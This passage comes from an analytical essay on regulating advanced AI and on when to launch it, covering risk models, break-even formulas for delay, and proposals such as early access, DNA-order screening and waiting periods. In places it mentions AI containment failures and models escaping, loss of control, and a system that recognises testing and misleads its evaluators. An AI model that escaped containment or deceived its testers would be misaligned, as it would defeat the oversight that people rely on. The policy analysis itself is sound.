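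Broughel accepts that existential risks may need more aggressive measures than ordinary ones. His criticism was fairer in 2023 than it is now, because the bills of 2026 specify who would test models and who could block them, and the containment failures have made loss of control less hypothetical. His demand for evidence that a measure would work is still reasonable, as the dispute over perplexity illustrates.

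The law professor Matthew Tokson defends early regulation in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equivalent. He argues that such estimates are rough but not arbitrary, because one can build them from parts that have precedents. For example, if there is an 80% chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people, a 30% chance that its goals conflict with human interests, and a 40% chance that this leads to extinction, then the overall chance of extinction is about 10%. Halving all three figures would give just over 1%, which is still far from negligible.

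Tokson then recommends maximin, a rule that compares options only by their worst outcomes. This part of the argument is less persuasive, because a restriction could also contribute to a catastrophe, such as an unstoppable pandemic or a war over AI. Tokson's rough estimates are more useful than the rule, since an analyst can estimate the dangers of restricting AI the same way and compare the two. He accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked were likely to outweigh the harms it prevented.

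A stranger objection, developed by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne with colleagues, is that making AI safer could increase the eventual harm. The argument depends on the assumptions that AI will fail sooner or later, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety work delays the failure until systems are more powerful. Similarly, a climber who is certain to fall is better off falling early, before climbing higher.

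Suppose that without safety work, an early AI system fails and kills 1,000 people, and everyone then stops development. With safety work, development continues to a system whose failure would kill a million. The safety work then reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 99.9% chance of preventing that failure.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone stops after a small failure. If companies carry on, the later disaster threatens them with or without the safety work, and the argument is no longer persuasive. The failures of July 2026 brought new attention from lawmakers, but Anthropic still released more capable models in September and November. Safety work can also limit the damage that a system of a given power does, for example by containing the system. The argument still gives a reason to combine safety work with a limit on capability, which restricts how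 powerful a system can be when it fails.

### Measures that could lower both risks

A regulator can limit a powerful model to selected users instead of banning it or allowing general release. In April 2026, Anthropic let a group of large technology companies and organizations that maintain widely used software try an early version of Mythos, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. It delayed general release until June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei later said the delay had probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

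Early access works only if the developer can keep the model from being stolen and the defenders have the staff to make repairs. Early access also has to reach hospitals, small towns and volunteer programmers. If only large companies get it, attackers may turn to everyone else, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk transfer. Other developers may catch up within about seven months, so a regulator should base the length of the head start on how quickly defenders can make repairs and set a firm end date.

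An exemption for medical research is harder to write. If it depends on the developer's stated purpose, a company could train a general model "for medicine" and use it for anything. A safer exemption would cover models trained only on biological or medical data, but such models can be dangerous too. The developers of Evo 2 therefore left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. This omission makes the model less useful to someone designing a pathogen, but also to some vaccine researchers, who might need supervised access to a fuller version.

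Checks on orders for custom-made DNA would interfere less with research than a restriction on AI. A person who designs a dangerous virus with AI usually has to buy its DNA, and many suppliers compare orders with a list of known threats. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that the checks often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The checks protect people whether or not the attacker used AI, and they barely affect vaccine research. However, they need regular updates, and every supplier has to take part.

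Waiting periods for internal use could reduce the danger that AI improves itself without adequate supervision, while doctors and defenders could keep using the models already on sale. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, but it exempts safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work is exempt and that no outsider can check the dates. Amodei and Kaplan both propose placing auditors inside companies, which would answer part of this objection if the auditors could publish their findings.

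Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments keep their options open while they do not yet know which of these measures they will need. Acting too early may lock in a bad rule, and waiting too long may leave a government unable to act. In practice, keeping options open could mean hiring technical experts, requiring companies to report incidents, and passing emergency powers before there is an emergency. These steps are far less burdensome than a pause and would make a later restriction better informed. But they reduce the target risk only if officials are willing to use the powers and there are some warning signs of a dangerous system.

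The trigger for such powers matters as much as the powers. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 under which, as Baker Botts describes it, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster. The model would have to threaten losses above $1 billion, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. A federal judge would also have to agree. This would prevent many regulatory false positives. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. In Kaivanto's terms, such a strict trigger makes sense when wrongly permitting a model does little more harm than wrongly restricting it, and that isn't true of a model that could escape permanently.

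## Calculating whether delaying AI lowers total risk

Pauses, waiting periods and capability limits all delay the most advanced AI. A delay may give researchers time to make AI safer. But if AI would help prevent pandemics or wars, a delay leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer. A short formula is enough to compare the two effects, though several of its numbers are hard to estimate.

### Risks run once and risks run every year

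The scientists who prepared the first nuclear test worried about a *transition risk*, a danger that comes from taking a step. It would arise at a single moment, and waiting a year would not have increased it. Nuclear arsenals carry a *state risk*, which comes from remaining in a situation. Every year brings another chance of war, so the total risk grows with time.

*Background risk* is the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than the technology being considered for delay. For AI, it includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Natural causes add very little. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that they have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. The man-made risk is much less certain. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), excluding AI, add up to about 9% over a century, or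 roughly 0.1% a year. The median answers of skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament imply a yearly risk closer to 0.01%.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that launching an advanced AI system now would cause an existential catastrophe with probability p₀, and that launching it after a delay of T years would do so with probability p₁. If the launch succeeds, AI removes a share f of the background risk b. During the delay, people face a yearly risk of b instead of (1 − f) × b, so waiting adds f × b × T to the total. After year T, the yearly risk is the same either way. For small probabilities, a delay therefore lowers total risk only if

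p₀ − p₁ > f × b × T

With invented figures of 0.1% for b, one half for f and ten years for T, the delay has to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.5 percentage points to lower total risk. Cutting it from 5% to 4% would be enough, but cutting it only to 4.8% would raise total risk. When p₀ is large, a smaller cut is enough, because people who do not survive the launch cannot benefit from a lower background risk. At a p₀ of 50%, the same delay has to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.25 percentage points.

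The result changes with the assumptions about background risk:

| Assumption | b | f | Cut in AI risk that a ten-year delay must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1% | 1/2 | 0.5 points |
| AI would remove all background risk | 0.1% | 1 | 1 point |
| AI would remove a tenth of it | 0.1% | 1/10 | 0.1 points |
| AI would increase it by half | 0.1% | −1/2 | None: AI risk could even rise by almost 0.5 points |
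| Existing AI has already tripled it | 0.3% | 1/2 | 1.5 points |

The factors in the last two rows have opposite effects. If advanced AI would make wars or engineered pandemics more likely even after a successful launch, a delay postpones that danger. But if weaker AI systems have already made the world more dangerous, and advanced AI would help people defend themselves, a delay does more harm.

A delay can also raise the risk from AI itself, for example if a less careful developer takes the lead. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut that risk by 1.5 points, but the change of leader would add 1.2. The delay would then cut AI risk by 0.3 points, which is less than the 0.5 points it adds from other hazards, so total risk would rise.

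Many current proposals involve much shorter delays. On the original figures, a 90-day wait, the longest Amodei suggests, would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.0125 points. Almost any useful safety work would achieve that, as long as the wait did not add a comparable danger.

A decision-maker can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as AI risk would fall by more than f × b in that year. Damon Binder derived a rule of this kind in 2021. If AI risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the original figures imply a wait of about 22 years, by which time the risk would be around 0.5%.

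### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The condition counts only catastrophes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also counts ordinary deaths and reaches a very different answer. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Some opponents compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on human extinction, compares it to heart surgery that might kill a patient who will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could find cures for most diseases and for aging.

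His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone's yearly chance of dying fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%.

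"Now or never" also leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI, so Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate in the model (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces AI risk. To maximize life expectancy, people should wait until AI risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

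The formula gives these waiting times:

| AI risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Delaying AI achieves little when safety research is slow, unless the risk is very high, and a short delay is enough when research is fast. Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and research progresses at a moderate or slow rate.

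### How ordinary deaths change the answer

If the risk from AI is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 22 years under the calculation that counts only catastrophes, but zero under Bostrom's. The harm from a year of delay is f × b, or 0.05%, in the first calculation and m₀ − m₁, or about 2.4%, in Bostrom's, which is nearly 50 times as large. Under Bostrom's calculation, a ten-year delay that removed all the risk from AI would raise life expectancy only if that risk had started above about 21%.

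Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of a short delay because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, which is lower because most people are far from old age. If safety research cuts AI risk by a tenth each year, using 0.75% instead of 2.5% lowers the risk at which people should stop waiting from about 19% to 6%. Ordinary deaths still make a year of delay about 15 times as harmful as background risk alone would.

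Bostrom also varies other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the 19% threshold drops to about 15%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the threshold rises to about 25%. If people gain less from their thousandth year than from their fiftieth, they should accept less risk and wait longer. A cure for aging that did not need superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, because most people would live to see the safer launch.

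### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until someone builds AGI, when they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that safety research would then progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that.

Under these assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best plan often includes a pause of a few months to a few years, after AGI exists but before people use it widely. In some versions, it is also worth speeding up earlier development to reach that productive period sooner.

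He also considers a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is and learns more from tests. As in adaptive regulation, the best plan is then to launch if the tests go well and wait otherwise. The tests in this model usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

The advice depends on a burst of progress at the end that no one has measured, and on a finished system being reasonably safe while researchers study it. Both assumptions could be wrong. A system that can tell when it is being tested could mislead the researchers, and the containment failures of July 2026 suggest that a system can be dangerous before launch.

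Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programs. Unused computing power and better methods could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

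He finds it safer for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But the lead may be only a few months. An international ban would be harder to evade, which also makes it more likely to become permanent.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In his paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, so extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people, not because it prevents later generations from existing. In 2003 he had counted later generations too, and argued that even a very long delay could be justified if it made extinction less likely.

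The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many people care about future generations and that the calculation measures people's well-being instead of their preferences. He expects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

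Häggström also complains that readers may conclude from the paper that AI companies should hurry, while Bostrom can answer critics of that conclusion by saying he was only working out the implications of one moral view. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

Replying to critics online, Bostrom wrote that he does not consider this moral view correct or endorse its conclusions overall. He sees it as one part of a more complex view and thinks the parts are useful to study separately. He argued that concern for family may lead people to want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake or an earlier one for their aging parents' sake. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future.

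The last reply is true, but people who care less about future people may still care whether there are any. Even modest concern for them changes the result. Suppose AI risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, and people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In Bostrom's model, they could wait about five years instead of launching AI immediately, which would reduce the risk to about 3%.

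The consent objection also applies to the surgery comparison, because a patient chooses an operation for himself. Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date differs between people. Old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than healthy young people, who have time to wait. An early launch would therefore impose a risk on some people partly for the benefit of others, as the first passenger airbags did.

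### Economic growth and the risk people would accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction every year that people use it. How long they should use it depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, and people should use AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last, and they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

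Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that people should accept very little risk of extinction when γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. But Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens lives by reducing deaths, as in Bostrom's model. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding some economic growth without AI and the option of pausing for safety research. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

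US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending 5% of national output each year on making AI safer, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. In most versions of his full model, at least 1% is justified. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a 0.3% risk of death.

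These results do not depend on future generations either, so someone who shares Bostrom's moral starting point also has a reason to spend heavily on safety. Spending that speeds up safety research lowers the risk from AI without prolonging the background risk, so it is better than a delay that reduces AI risk by the same amount.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider faster progress in all technologies, not only AI. If danger depends on which technologies exist, faster progress shortens each dangerous period. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% yearly risk until it develops good defenses. The total risk is about 10% if that takes 50 years and about 5% if it takes 25. Stopping progress halfway would be worse than either, because the yearly risk would never end. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall.

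Speed has a less predictable effect on transition risks. It makes no difference to the total risk if each new technology carries a fixed danger whenever people develop it, but faster progress raises the total if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

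This is a good argument against stopping technological progress in general, but a weaker one against delaying AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that it may be safer to promote vaccines and discourage tools for engineering pathogens than to speed up or slow down both. They also assume, in part of their argument, that governments regulate risk well. Their models provide little information about how much safer delay would make a single dangerous technology, which is the left side of the break-even condition.

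### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers only the danger from AI, leaving out background risk and ordinary deaths. Gan imagines a regulator who promises that the chance of a catastrophe will never exceed a fixed monthly ceiling, and that no stage of AI development will be delayed by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

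The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, AI advances at full speed for 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan uses the group's other judgments to infer that a month of safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger.

Without safety research, the danger from the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling requires almost six halvings. Each takes 2.9 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety, or about 17 months in total. The developer has 30 months, including the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can bring the danger down to the ceiling in that time.

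Gan describes a plan that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. The developer spends a year only on safety, then follows its original development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. At 0.69, the chance of a catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

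Bostrom prefers a late pause, but Gan usually finds an early one better. In the basic scenario, a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 15% if it comes at the very start. Early research helps more because it protects every later model. If safety research instead triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final models, the best time to pause is around month nine. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%, so the date matters less than having the pause. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends largely on how well research on today's models applies to stronger ones.

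If safety research achieved nothing, slowing AI development would increase the risk, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's scenario, limits on computing power that stretched development from 18 months to 30 would then raise the chance of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The 75% figure is also much higher than most estimates. Gan mentions the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% estimate of the chance that AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If a regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion, safety research would still need the same productivity.

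### The numbers that decide the answer

Every model that considers a delay depends on the effect of safety research, which is among the least certain quantities in these calculations. The death rate is known most precisely, but it matters only to someone who counts ordinary deaths.

| Quantity | Current estimates or assumptions | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI without a delay | 5% to 10% (surveys of researchers), 25% (Samotsvety), 75% (AI Futures Project) | Poorly; these are judgments about different events and periods |
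| Yearly background risk | Natural: below 1 in 870,000; man-made: about 0.01% to 0.1% | Natural part fairly well, man-made part poorly |
| Share of background risk that AI would remove | From below zero to nearly all | Unknown; it depends on how people use AI |
| Effect of safety research on AI risk | 8.3% less later danger per month (Gan's scenario) | Unmeasured |
| Danger that a delay would add | A rival might catch up in about a year if the leader stopped (AI Futures Project) | The lead roughly, its effect on risk hardly at all |
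| Yearly death rate | About 0.75% now; 2.5% in Bostrom's model | Very well |
| Average remaining life after a successful launch | 60 to 1,400 years (Bostrom's examples) | Unknown |
| How quickly extra income loses value (γ) | Usually 2 or less | Moderately, but small differences change the result |
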